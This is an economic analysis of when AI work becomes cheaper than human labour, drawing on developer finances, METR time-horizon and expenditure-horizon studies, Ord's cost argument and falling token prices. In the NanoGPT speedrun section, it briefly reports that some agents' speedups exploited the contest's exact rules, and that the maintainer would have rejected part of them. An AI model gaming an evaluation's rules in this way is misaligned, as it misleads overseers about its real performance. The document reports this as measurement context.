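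Investors fund training based on the revenue they expect, so developers can spend more than they earn. A forecaster therefore has to judge investors' expectations as well as the developer's current income. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes plans for infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than the leading companies' profits. It nonetheless concludes from Anthropic's experience that a lack of financing is unlikely to stop growth in the near future.

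Counting training costs can also make a forecast date too late. If a forecaster spreads the cost over the few hours of work that a new model does at first, the average cost will be high, but it will fall as use expands because nobody has to pay for training again. According to an estimate listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once, all based on leading models. If 33 million agents each worked 2,000 hours a year, even a fixed cost of $100 billion would add only about $1.50 an hour.

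Others would control much of the necessary hardware. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thought the leading developers together probably used less than half. A developer whose model could replace well-paid workers would have good reason to rent some of the rest. A job may therefore be impossible for machines until somebody finishes a training run and cheaper by machine soon afterwards, instead of its cost falling gradually toward the wage.

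### Paying for ability in training or in use

Developers have some choice about where to spend their computing. They can train a small model for longer than would be economical if training were the only cost, because a small model needs fewer operations for each token it produces. They can also save on training and spend more on running the model, as in Epoch AI's GATE. The cheaper choice depends on how much work the model will do:

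> total cost = training cost + running cost per hour × hours of work

Suppose that, in the earlier example, the fully trained model that runs for $2 an hour cost $1 billion to create, and the model with a tenth of the training, which runs for $200 an hour, cost $100 million. The first costs $900 million more to train but saves $198 an hour, so it becomes cheaper overall after about 4.5 million hours of work, roughly what 2,300 full-time employees do in a year. The less trained model may therefore be the better purchase for a rare kind of expert problem, but it would be far more expensive for customer service, which takes many more hours.

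Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, which moves spending from training to use. The user pays for the extra tokens on every task, and wider use doesn't lower that cost per task. Some of the models' ability comes from this extra computation, but they still need expensive training, during which developers run them on large numbers of practice problems.

At $200 an hour, the less trained model in the example could do the job years before anyone would use it to replace a worker who costs $46.89. Forecasters who treat the first demonstration as the crossing date will therefore predict it too early. They may predict it too late if they assume that the $200 will fall only as fast as chip prices, because a developer who sees enough demand can pay for more training and bring the cost down to $2.

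The leading AI companies spend heavily on both training and running models. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI's computing in 2024 cost $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research and $1.8 billion for running models, or about 30% of the total for running them. For Anthropic in 2025, it estimated $4.1 billion for developing models and $2.7 billion, or 40% of the total, for running them.

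The difference between the two companies is not good evidence of a trend, because they account differently for sales made through cloud companies. Microsoft, Amazon and other cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic counts all the revenue from these sales and pays for the computing. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the computing, so its accounts from that period understate the cost of running its models.

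### Do current prices cover the full cost?

Anthropic's filing allows a better test of prices than these estimates do. The figures for 2025 come from Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*, the figures for the second quarter of 2026 from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026), and the third-quarter figures from the research firm Sacra.

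| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | $0.63 |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| July to September 2026 | about $17 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

The compute figures cover both training new models and serving customers. In the second quarter, customers paid Anthropic twice its total compute cost, so on average it does not sell its models below their running cost. Some customers on fixed subscriptions may still use more than they pay for.

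Full cost also includes staff and everything else the company buys. By Lorica's account, Anthropic covered all of it in the second quarter, with an operating profit of $974 million, or 8% of revenue. The first half of the year is less clear. Tully reports an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, which leaves out pay in the form of shares. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, gives an operating loss of more than $700 million. The loss is the better figure for this purpose, because a developer has to pay its researchers one way or another. It is about 4% of the half-year's revenue of $16.3 billion, so slightly higher prices would have covered the full cost if customers had bought as much. (The net loss of about $80 billion for the same period came mostly from revaluing notes that investors can convert into shares, and has no bearing on the cost of AI work.)

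OpenAI was much further from covering its costs in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, based on accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI would have needed 2.6 times as much revenue to cover its costs. It could not realistically get there by raising every price by that factor, since many people use ChatGPT for free and others would stop paying. But if the full cost of AI work were 2.6 times its price, a crossing date based on prices would be about three and a half years too early, assuming costs fall at the same rate as GPU prices. With Anthropic's 4% gap, the date would be two months too early.

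Critics of the industry think investors are paying part of the customers' bill. Kedrosky calls Anthropic "a bank with a money-losing AI side gig", because in the first half of 2026 it earned $1.1 billion in interest on its investors' money, more than its operating loss. The interest will disappear as Anthropic spends the cash. Kedrosky also points out that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who pay by usage, which exposes the company to falling token prices.

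Anthropic's future commitments strengthen the critics' case. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing capacity, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) stresses that its customers, however, can leave at any time. Contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel turn running costs into fixed costs. If demand disappoints, Anthropic will pay for idle chips and its average cost per hour will rise. Its prices might still fall, since serving one more customer on chips it has already paid for would cost very little. Heavy losses at a developer therefore don't imply that users will soon pay more.

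Recent accounts support the other side. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half and an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter. Growth also makes a developer's accounts look less profitable than its individual models are. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold each year. Suppose that a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $2 billion after running costs the following year, while the developer spends $4 billion training its successor. That year's accounts show a loss of $2 billion, although the first model earned twice its training cost.

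That defense holds only if the successor sells too, and developers can't simply stop training to collect their profits. Lorica warns that cutting research might improve Anthropic's margins for a while but would give competitors an opening. The accounts support the defenders on running costs, while the critics' better evidence concerns full cost, above all at OpenAI. A firm with a model already available can rely on the finding about running costs, but full cost should concern a forecaster who expects several more generations of ever larger training runs.

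The price developers pay for computing could also hide a subsidy. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which finance it, sell it computing power and bring in more than 40% of its revenue. If a supplier gave Anthropic a discount to protect its investment, the supplier would bear the cost and Anthropic's margin would look healthier. The terms of computing deals clearly affect that margin, since Anthropic blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute, as Sacra reports.

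### The cost of fitting AI to a job

Employers also have fixed costs. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured them for computer vision, an earlier technology in which a firm typically adapts an image-recognition model to one task, such as spotting damaged goods. For each task, the study compared wages with the full cost of building and running a system.

The researchers picked 414 tasks that computer vision might do in American non-farm businesses from a US government database of nearly 20,000 work tasks. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be, and got an average of nine answers per task. They used the required accuracy and the task's complexity to estimate how many example images a system would need, and from that the cost of data and training. They added $1.765 million for engineering and $242,840 a year for maintenance, both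 from an earlier case study, and assumed that a system lasts five years. They counted a task as worth automating if the total was less than the workers' pay for the time spent on it.

Running the systems cost almost nothing. The researchers allowed one hour of rented chip time for each hour of human work. At a rental price of 34 cents an hour and 85% use, this came to 40 cents per hour of work. They thought even this estimate was too high, because the chip could judge almost 14,000 images a second. Anyone comparing only hourly running costs with wages would have predicted that machines would replace people at all of these tasks.

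Their example of a small bakery shows why that would be wrong. Five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients, so a system that did the checking would save about $14,000 a year. Maintenance alone would cost 17 times that amount. Even with benefits added to the bakers' pay, a bakery would need about 150 bakers for the savings to cover the engineering costs, not including data or computing.

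For most firms, as for the bakery, automating vision tasks would cost more than it saves. Svanberg and colleagues found that the vision tasks a single firm could profitably automate accounted for only 23% of the pay for such tasks. Vision tasks made up 1.6% of all pay in these businesses, so about 0.4% of total pay was at risk. A firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

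The results changed little when the researchers varied their assumptions one at a time. No single change to the costs raised the share from 23% to more than 33%, and assuming that a system was worth twice as much as the worker it replaced raised it only to 30%. Even with free data, free computing and a small engineering team costing $165,000 at the start and $122,840 a year, the share reached only 49%. In general, each time costs fell by the same factor, the share rose by the same number of percentage points.

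Scale made a far greater difference. If one system could do a task for every firm in the country, automation would be cheaper than human labor for tasks that make up 88% of vision wages, and sharing a system within each industry would achieve most of this gain. The study gives three reasons to doubt that this will happen soon. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not recognize cancer in an ultrasound image, firms may refuse to share their data, and selling one product to thousands of different businesses is slow and expensive.

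General-purpose models remove part of this obstacle. Their developers spread the cost of training over customers in every industry, and a firm can often give such a model a new task by writing instructions instead of collecting thousands of examples. Svanberg and colleagues expected language models to transfer between workplaces more easily than vision models, but thought firms would still need to adapt them to specialized knowledge, such as details of their own products. They also thought general models were unlikely to replace specialized vision systems entirely, because the necessary images are often private or have never been recorded.

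For work that a general-purpose model can do from instructions, the 23% is therefore probably much too low. The 49% is a closer guide for a firm that still needs a small engineering team, and the 88% for one that can use a finished product. The bakery cannot justify a $165,000 project, but it could afford a camera and a subscription costing a few hundred dollars a month. Scale remains a problem where a task requires new equipment, connections to old software or knowledge that exists only inside the firm. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), a follow-up study that also considers automating part of a task, estimates that the work worth automating for single firms accounts for only about 11% of vision-related pay, and that the share is far higher when the whole economy shares a system. It argues that the same mechanisms apply to language models.

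General-purpose models also make running costs important again. A vision system classifies an image in a fraction of a second, but an agent may read files, generate thousands of tokens of reasoning and start over when an attempt fails. An employer that saves a million dollars on engineering by using a general-purpose model still has to pay for those tokens on every task.

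## What AI agents cost per hour of human work replaced

Comparing an agent's token bill with a wage requires knowing how long a person would take to do the same task. The agent's own working time is of little use, because it may finish in ten minutes what takes a programmer an afternoon.

> hourly cost = inference cost of the task ÷ hours a person would need

An agent that uses $6 worth of tokens on a task that would take a person two hours costs $3 per hour of human work replaced. If the person costs $120 an hour, the cost ratio is $6 ÷ $240, or 2.5%.

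Most of the evidence comes from METR's tests on software tasks. METR times people on the tasks, has a model attempt them, and fits a curve to the model's success rate against the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. It grew from a few seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to a few hours for the best models of 2025. An agent's cost per hour of human work replaced stays the same if the cost of a task at the horizon grows as fast as the horizon. If the cost grows faster, agents can do longer tasks but become more expensive per hour of work replaced, and a forecast based on the time horizon alone will predict that they become cheaper than people too early.

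### Ord's evidence that hourly costs are rising

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), suspected that costs were growing faster. Over seven years, models had grown about 4,000-fold in size, and the tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. These figures could not settle the question, because researchers had also made models far more efficient. METR's total spending on each model could not settle it either. METR wants to find the best a model can do, so it keeps adding computing until performance stops improving, and sometimes goes far past that point.

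Ord instead used a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. It plots each model's time horizon against the amount the model may spend on a task. The human line is nearly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The agents' curves climb and then flatten, so beyond some budget more computing hardly lengthens the tasks they can do. Ord marked two points on each curve:

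- The sweet spot is where the hourly cost is lowest. Just before it, 10% more spending lengthens the time horizon by more than 10%, and just after it by less.
- The saturation point is where the plateau begins. Ord placed it where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%, and admitted that this threshold was somewhat arbitrary.

A human software engineer cost $120 an hour at best. The agents' best rates ranged from $0.40 an hour, for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Their rates were much higher on tasks near the limit of their ability:

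| Model | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at the sweet spot | $13 at the start of the plateau |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at the sweet spot | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |

At $350 an hour, o3 would use $525 on a task that an engineer does for $180, and it would fail half the time.

Models with longer horizons also had higher hourly costs, at both their sweet spots and their saturation points. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend depends partly on increases in spending that cannot continue. On this view, the first model to reach a given time horizon is too expensive for ordinary use, so employers have to wait for its cost to fall, and that wait would get longer as horizons grow.

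Ord was cautious about the absolute figures because OpenAI's reasoning models looked surprisingly expensive next to Anthropic's and xAI's, and METR had apparently estimated their prices from those of an older model, o1. The true costs might be several times lower, so Ord advised against relying on the finding that some agents cost as much as people. A second METR chart, which uses tokens instead of dollars and covers more models, showed the same link between horizon and cost but a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest. Ord also wanted data on more models, a plot of hourly cost against release date and a numerical estimate of the trend, which the first chart could not provide.

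### The case for a cost ratio of 3%

An AI agent's bill can rise because it does longer tasks, even if its cost per hour of human work replaced stays the same. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (February 2026), an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, separates this kind of growth from growth in computing use relative to what a person would cost. If a model costs $2 to run on a task that takes a person one hour, and its successor costs $16 on a task that takes a person eight hours, both cost $2 per hour of human work. Employers could benefit from growth in task size indefinitely, but growth in cost relative to human labor has to stop somewhere near the human wage.

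Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, but its charts illustrate the argument with invented data and do not test it. It thought some of the advances behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad were exceptions that probably came from using much more computing relative to human cost. Where answers are easy to check, it thought an eightfold increase in computing might typically double the time horizon, so each doubling would multiply the hourly cost by four.

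A 2026 reply to Ord examined this question using METR's records of individual attempts. It estimated the cost of each attempt from its token count and the model's listed prices, then divided that by the cost of having a human do the same task. For each model, it took the median ratio among successful attempts at tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as the model's time horizon. Recent leading models cost roughly 3% as much as a human, or $3.60 per hour of work replaced for an engineer paid $120 an hour. The ratio had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

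The reply also gives a reason why Ord's figures are so much higher. Ord divides the budget a model needs to reach a given time horizon by the length of that horizon. But the horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of every length. When a larger budget lets a model finish a few eight-hour tasks, the curve shifts and the 50% point moves up, say from two hours to three. Ord's method then divides a budget large enough for eight-hour tasks by only three hours.

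GPT-5, for example, completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but reached a time horizon in that range only with a budget of more than $10 per task. Budgets above $10 lengthened its horizon mostly through successes on tasks of four to sixteen hours. According to the reply, Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. That alone would multiply the hourly cost by 2.5. The rest of the gap arises because a budget has to cover the most expensive tasks, while a typical success uses far less. Across models, a version of Ord's method with updated prices gave $5 to $59 an hour, which was 9 to 64 times the median cost of actual successes.

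The objection is sound, because a firm that budgets $10 for a task pays only $1.29 if the agent finishes it for that amount. Ord's figures are better read as the cost of extending the range of tasks a model can do, not the cost of an hour of work within that range.

### What the successes leave out

The 3% figure also has a weakness, because it counts only successes. Among tasks of the same length, a model is more likely to complete the ones that are easy for it, and those are also cheap. Suppose an agent attempts ten two-hour tasks, spending $3 on each of the five it completes and $30 on each of the five it fails. The median success costs 1.25% of the $240 an engineer would charge per task. But the total bill is $165, or $33 per success, which is almost 14% of the engineer's charge.

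The reply includes two checks for this. Including failed attempts raised the ratio noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which use a lot of computing even when they fail, but made little difference for most other models. Ratios also stayed well below one at the 80% time horizon, where a model completes most tasks, leaving less room for selection.

A further test largely avoids the problem. It caps spending on each task at a fraction of its human cost and looks for the longest task that a model has at least an even chance of completing within the cap:

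> chance of an affordable success = chance of success × chance that a success costs less than the cap

After 2024, this horizon doubled about every three months without a cap on cost, and every 3.0 to 3.3 months with a cap at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of human cost. For an engineer paid $120 an hour, the strictest cap is $3.75 per hour of human work. An employer who stops every attempt at that cap loses at most that amount per hour of work on each failure. If half the attempts succeed, all the attempts together cost at most $7.50 per hour of completed work, a sixteenth of the engineer's wage.

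Strict caps shorten the horizon somewhat and exclude some models, so the trend under them is based on fewer and cheaper models. METR recorded only the total number of tokens for most attempts, so the reply's estimates assume that models read about as many tokens as they wrote, which roughly matched the few attempts with exact costs. Models also ran in different software frameworks, which can change how many tokens they use. These errors could change the 3% figure considerably, but they could hide a rising trend only if they grew with the time horizon.

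The choice of method greatly affects a forecast. Ord's reading puts GPT-5's cost at $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while the other method's figure of $1.29 for a task of about an hour and a half works out to 86 cents an hour. If running costs fell only as fast as GPU prices, a difference of this size would move the crossing date by more than 17 years. For tasks that a model can already do, the lower figure is much closer to what an employer would pay for computing. However, it leaves out the cost of checking the work, and METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs.

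### How long is an hour?

Ord and the reply both rely on METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. For each task, METR uses the average time of the people who succeeded, or a rough estimate if nobody did. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in these times matter. The doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less reliable, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

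An error of that size in the human times could put the ratio anywhere from 1.3% to 7% instead of 3%. Agents would still be far cheaper than engineers, so the uncertainty about human times cannot explain the gap between Ord's figures and the reply's.

These comparisons count failures differently for people and machines. Ord stresses that an agent at its horizon fails half the time, but METR's human times leave out failed human attempts, which employers also pay for. ErnestScribbler found that including them lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%. Dividing the same budget by these longer horizons would lower Ord's hourly costs by about a fifth to a third. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, a possibility that remains untested, the recorded times would understate how long those tasks take an ordinary programmer, and even the horizons' doubling time could be wrong.

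The difficulty of a task for AI also rises unevenly with the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily again. Extending an AI system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

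This makes trends in hourly cost harder to interpret. If a slightly better model moves from three-minute to 30-minute tasks and uses three times as many tokens on them, its hourly cost falls by 70%. The next tenfold increase in task length requires a much larger gain in ability, so it may raise the cost per task by more. Costs measured when small gains in ability greatly increased task length are therefore weak evidence of what week-long tasks will cost.

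### The budget at which people become the better buy

METR scores its tasks as pass or fail, which suits programs that either work or don't. Much valuable work has no such threshold, because more effort keeps improving the result. In July 2026, METR proposed another measure for this kind of work, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

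The measure assumes that agents run out of useful ideas sooner than people do. METR compares research to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the low-hanging fruit, but running it again doesn't double the harvest because it returns to the same branches. People pick more slowly but can also reach the higher branches.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most successful contestants, who estimated that they had spent 142 hours on six improvements with a total speedup of 9.8%. Their estimates, combined with an AI model's estimates of the effort behind the other improvements, suggested about 16 hours of work per 1% of speedup. At $150 an hour,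 each 1% would cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

The estimated cost of human progress is probably too low because it leaves out the work of the researchers whose published ideas the contestants borrowed. It also leaves out background thinking and discussion, which one contestant put at about 500 hours over a year, or 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records. The six improvements in the interviews took an average of 24 hours each, so counting the background work could double the estimate.

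METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips for experiments, and asked them to improve the March 2026 record. It remeasured their solutions after the runs because random variation in training times had made some look faster than they were. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no improvement, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, sped up training by about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 by about 1%.

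At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, which METR estimates would produce a speedup of 1.3%. Opus 4.8 had achieved almost all of its 1.5% speedup by the time it had spent $3,300 of its $10,000 budget. A person with the full $10,000 would have been expected to achieve about 4%.

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR had given the agents constant access to 32 chips, which they probably used wastefully. In a run that used all $10,000, the tokens would have cost $1,000 to $3,000. The human labor for a 1.5% speedup would cost $3,750, so Opus 4.8 was cheaper than a person if only tokens are counted, but almost three times as expensive once experiments are included. METR left chip costs out of the human figure, but the contestants needed far less computing. One of them spent about $3,000 on chips over 18 records.

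Less wasteful experiments would lower the bill but, in METR's view, would not greatly change the expenditure horizon. Once an agent's progress has leveled off, the point where people overtake it depends mainly on how much it achieved in total. For the same reason, the price of human progress matters a great deal:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
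| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If the true human cost is twice METR's estimate, the horizons should be much longer than the headline figures. But the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, because some changes exploited the contest's exact rules.

The expenditure horizon can exceed the amount that a sensible buyer would spend on an agent. Suppose that an agent achieves a 1% speedup for $500, then makes no further progress. Its expenditure horizon is $2,500 if a person would cost that much to achieve the same speedup. The buyer should stop the agent at $500, save $2,000 and hire a person for further progress. A single hourly rate does not reflect this division of labor or the possibility that a person working with an agent does better than either alone, which METR did not test.

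Newer models have since replaced those in the test. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* called the early results underwhelming but noted that the newest generation could change that. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities in AI research are also getting harder to measure. If agents come to outperform people at every budget, the two lines never cross and there is no expenditure horizon. A forecaster could still compare how much agents and people spend to reach the same result.

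Time horizons have a similar limit. The UK AI Security Institute reported that models in one set of tests succeeded so often that it could calculate a horizon only by restricting them to 2.5 million tokens.

### Cheap or impossible

METR researcher Tom Cunningham relies on the flat part of the agents' curves in a short note, *Expenditure on Agents* (2026). He argues that, with few exceptions, an agent either does a task more cheaply than a person or cannot do it at all.

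If this is right, an average hourly rate is misleading. Suppose a job consists of ten one-hour tasks, and an agent does seven of them for $1 each but fails the other three at any price. Its measured rate is $1 an hour, less than a hundredth of an engineer's, yet it cannot replace the engineer. Halving the price of tokens would save the employer $3.50 but would not automate any more tasks. When the agent takes over the whole job then depends on when a better model arrives.

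Cunningham also shows why spending on agents may understate their importance. A firm should go on buying an agent's work until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of value. At that point:

> spending ÷ value = percentage rise in value from 1% more spending

If 1% more spending on agents raises the value of their work by only 0.1%, the firm gets $10 of value for each dollar it spends on them. If the figure for people is 0.5%, it gets $2 per dollar. The firm could therefore spend the same on both and get five times as much value from the agents. This calculation assumes that the two kinds of work are separate and that their values add up. Under that assumption, a small AI budget is not good evidence that AI does little.

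Ord and Cunningham disagree mainly about how many tasks lie in the expensive middle. If many do, agents will be able to do tasks years before employers can afford to use them, and the price trend will largely determine when adoption happens. With few such tasks, employers can use a new ability almost as soon as it exists. The 3% ratio supports Cunningham's view that there are few, as do earlier tests on AI research tasks, in which agents beat people on small budgets and lost on large ones. But the middle may be growing. In the NanoGPT test, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 did not improve with more spending, while newer models kept improving, although ever more slowly, as their spending rose into the thousands of dollars. Developers also sell higher-priced versions of their models that use more computing, which would attract few customers if the extra computing achieved nothing.

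The reply to Ord also concludes from the low ratio that spending more on computing can only bring automation forward. If agents can already do their work for 3% of the human price, employers can pay for much more computing wherever it helps, and any tasks this makes possible are in addition to those on METR's trend. This holds as long as the cheap option remains, but the additional tasks will not necessarily cost 3% too.

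### Three dollars and a hundred thousand

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each well defined and with a final answer. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

If a problem takes an expert eight hours, the AI's $3 cost works out to less than 38 cents per hour of human work replaced. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, the expert would cost $960, so the AI costs about 0.3% as much. If the typical problem takes only two hours, the ratio is just over 1%. At the average cost of American private-sector labor, which is far too low for a leading physicist, an eight-hour day costs $375 and the ratio is 0.8%. A failure rate of one in 50 barely changes these ratios.

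The estimate of human cost also needs correcting. Several of the model's correct answers were first marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors, so an employer who wants a correct answer would have to pay for more than an expert's first attempt. The price does not include choosing the problem and stating it precisely, which may be the larger part of a physicist's research.

The other case cost more than 30,000 times as much. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic described how its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a serious weakness in HAWK. HAWK was not yet in use, but it was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers cannot forge. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

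We can't calculate the cost per hour of human work replaced, because nobody knows how long people would have taken to find the weakness in HAWK. Experts had reviewed it for two years without finding the weakness. Dividing the cost by the machine's 60 hours gives $1,667 an hour, about 14 times the wage of Ord's engineer, but that is the cost per hour of machine work.

At $120 an hour, $100,000 pays for about 830 hours, or five months of one person's full-time work. If a specialist would have needed longer than that, the model was cheaper. The two years of review make this plausible but don't prove it, since the reviewers had other things to do and may have spent only a few hundred hours on HAWK between them. The researcher's 60 hours add only $7,200 at the same rate.

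A fair comparison would also count failures on both sides:

> expected cost of a discovery = cost of one attempt ÷ chance of success

If one such project in five succeeds, a machine discovery costs $500,000 on average. If a specialist paid $240,000 a year has a 10% chance of making the discovery in that time, a human discovery costs $2.4 million. These probabilities are invented, and a single success is not enough to estimate the real ones. As the specialist's chance of success approaches zero, the cost of a human discovery grows without limit and the cost ratio becomes meaningless.

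When people have not managed to do a piece of work, the buyer has to compare the machine's cost with the value of the result. Finding a flaw in a signature standard before banks and governments adopt it could easily be worth more than $100,000. The designers of the signature scheme HAWK withdrew it the day after Anthropic published its findings, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). The decision to run the model would not have depended on wages, because no employee was available to do the same work for less.

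A forecast based only on wages will therefore predict that some of AI's economic effects arrive later than they do. An expensive model, like the supercomputers in Moravec's argument, can pay for itself by solving problems that people cannot, even while it is still too expensive to take over anyone's job.

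## How fast the price of AI work is falling

How long a capable model stays too expensive for a job depends on how fast its price falls. Epoch AI's GPU data imply that chip prices fall tenfold only every 8.2 years. But employers pay for a model's work, which also gets cheaper when developers find ways to produce the same answers with less computing or accept lower profits. Recent estimates of the fall range from 7% a year to 13-fold a year, partly because they track different prices.

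### Four prices

- The price per token for one model comes from its developer's price list, followed from month to month.
- The price per token at constant quality compares models of equal ability, so a better model at an unchanged price counts as a price cut.
- The price per benchmark score is the cost of running the cheapest model that reaches a given score on a standard test. It depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as on the price of each.
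- The price per completed task is the total token bill divided by the number of tasks the model finishes.

The price per token, the cost per attempt and the cost per completed task can move in different directions. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 10,000 tokens per task and succeeds 40% of the time. Its successor costs $5 per million, uses 40,000 tokens and succeeds 80% of the time. The price per token has halved, the cost of an attempt has doubled from 10 to 20 cents, and a completed task costs 25 cents with either model. The older model's price may not have changed.

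Estimating a crossing date requires the price per completed task, for the tasks in the job and at a quality the employer would accept, because that is the work employers pay wages for. Nobody has a long record of that price. The best substitute is the price of reaching a given benchmark score, since it includes token use and assumes that buyers switch to the cheapest model that is good enough. The price of a single model is the worst substitute, because few employers have to stay with an old model.

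### Thirteenfold a year

In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman and Emberson (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. They found that the price fell by about 47% a quarter. Over a year, that leaves about 8% of the original price (0.53⁴), a 13-fold fall.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 per question, about a 725-fold drop. The average trend would have cut the cost only about 47-fold in 18 months.

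The pace also varied by subject, with costs falling 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics problems and 7- to 10-fold on game puzzles. But the cost of a given score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

Nils Lehr, a reader of the summary, objected that AI companies make losses, so prices may have fallen partly because investors cover more of the cost. A subsidy would distort the trend only if it grew, and even a large increase would not distort it much. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were 2.6 times its revenue. If its costs had equaled its revenue at the start of Epoch AI's three years of data, the underlying cost would still have fallen more than ninefold a year.

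### Five- to tenfold, and the part due to algorithms

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also measured the cost of reaching a given score, but with a different method and over a shorter period. They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark. Then they fitted this equation:

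> log(cost of running the benchmark) = constant + b₁ × score + b₂ × time

The coefficient b₂ measures how fast the cost changes when the score stays the same. The score is transformed to stretch differences near 0% and 100%. The main results exclude every model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, since a cost-conscious buyer would not choose it.

| Benchmark | Annual fall in cost | 90% interval |
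|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

A factor below one means the cost rose, so the software data are compatible with no fall in cost. That estimate is based on only 13 data points. This uncertainty matters for forecasting because fixing real software resembles paid work more than the other two tests do.

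Gundlach and colleagues then asked how much of the fall came from better algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data and more efficient model designs. They looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition between hosting companies should keep the price of these models close to the cost of computing. For these models, the cost of reaching a given score fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on Mock AIME. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, they attributed roughly a threefold fall each year to algorithms.

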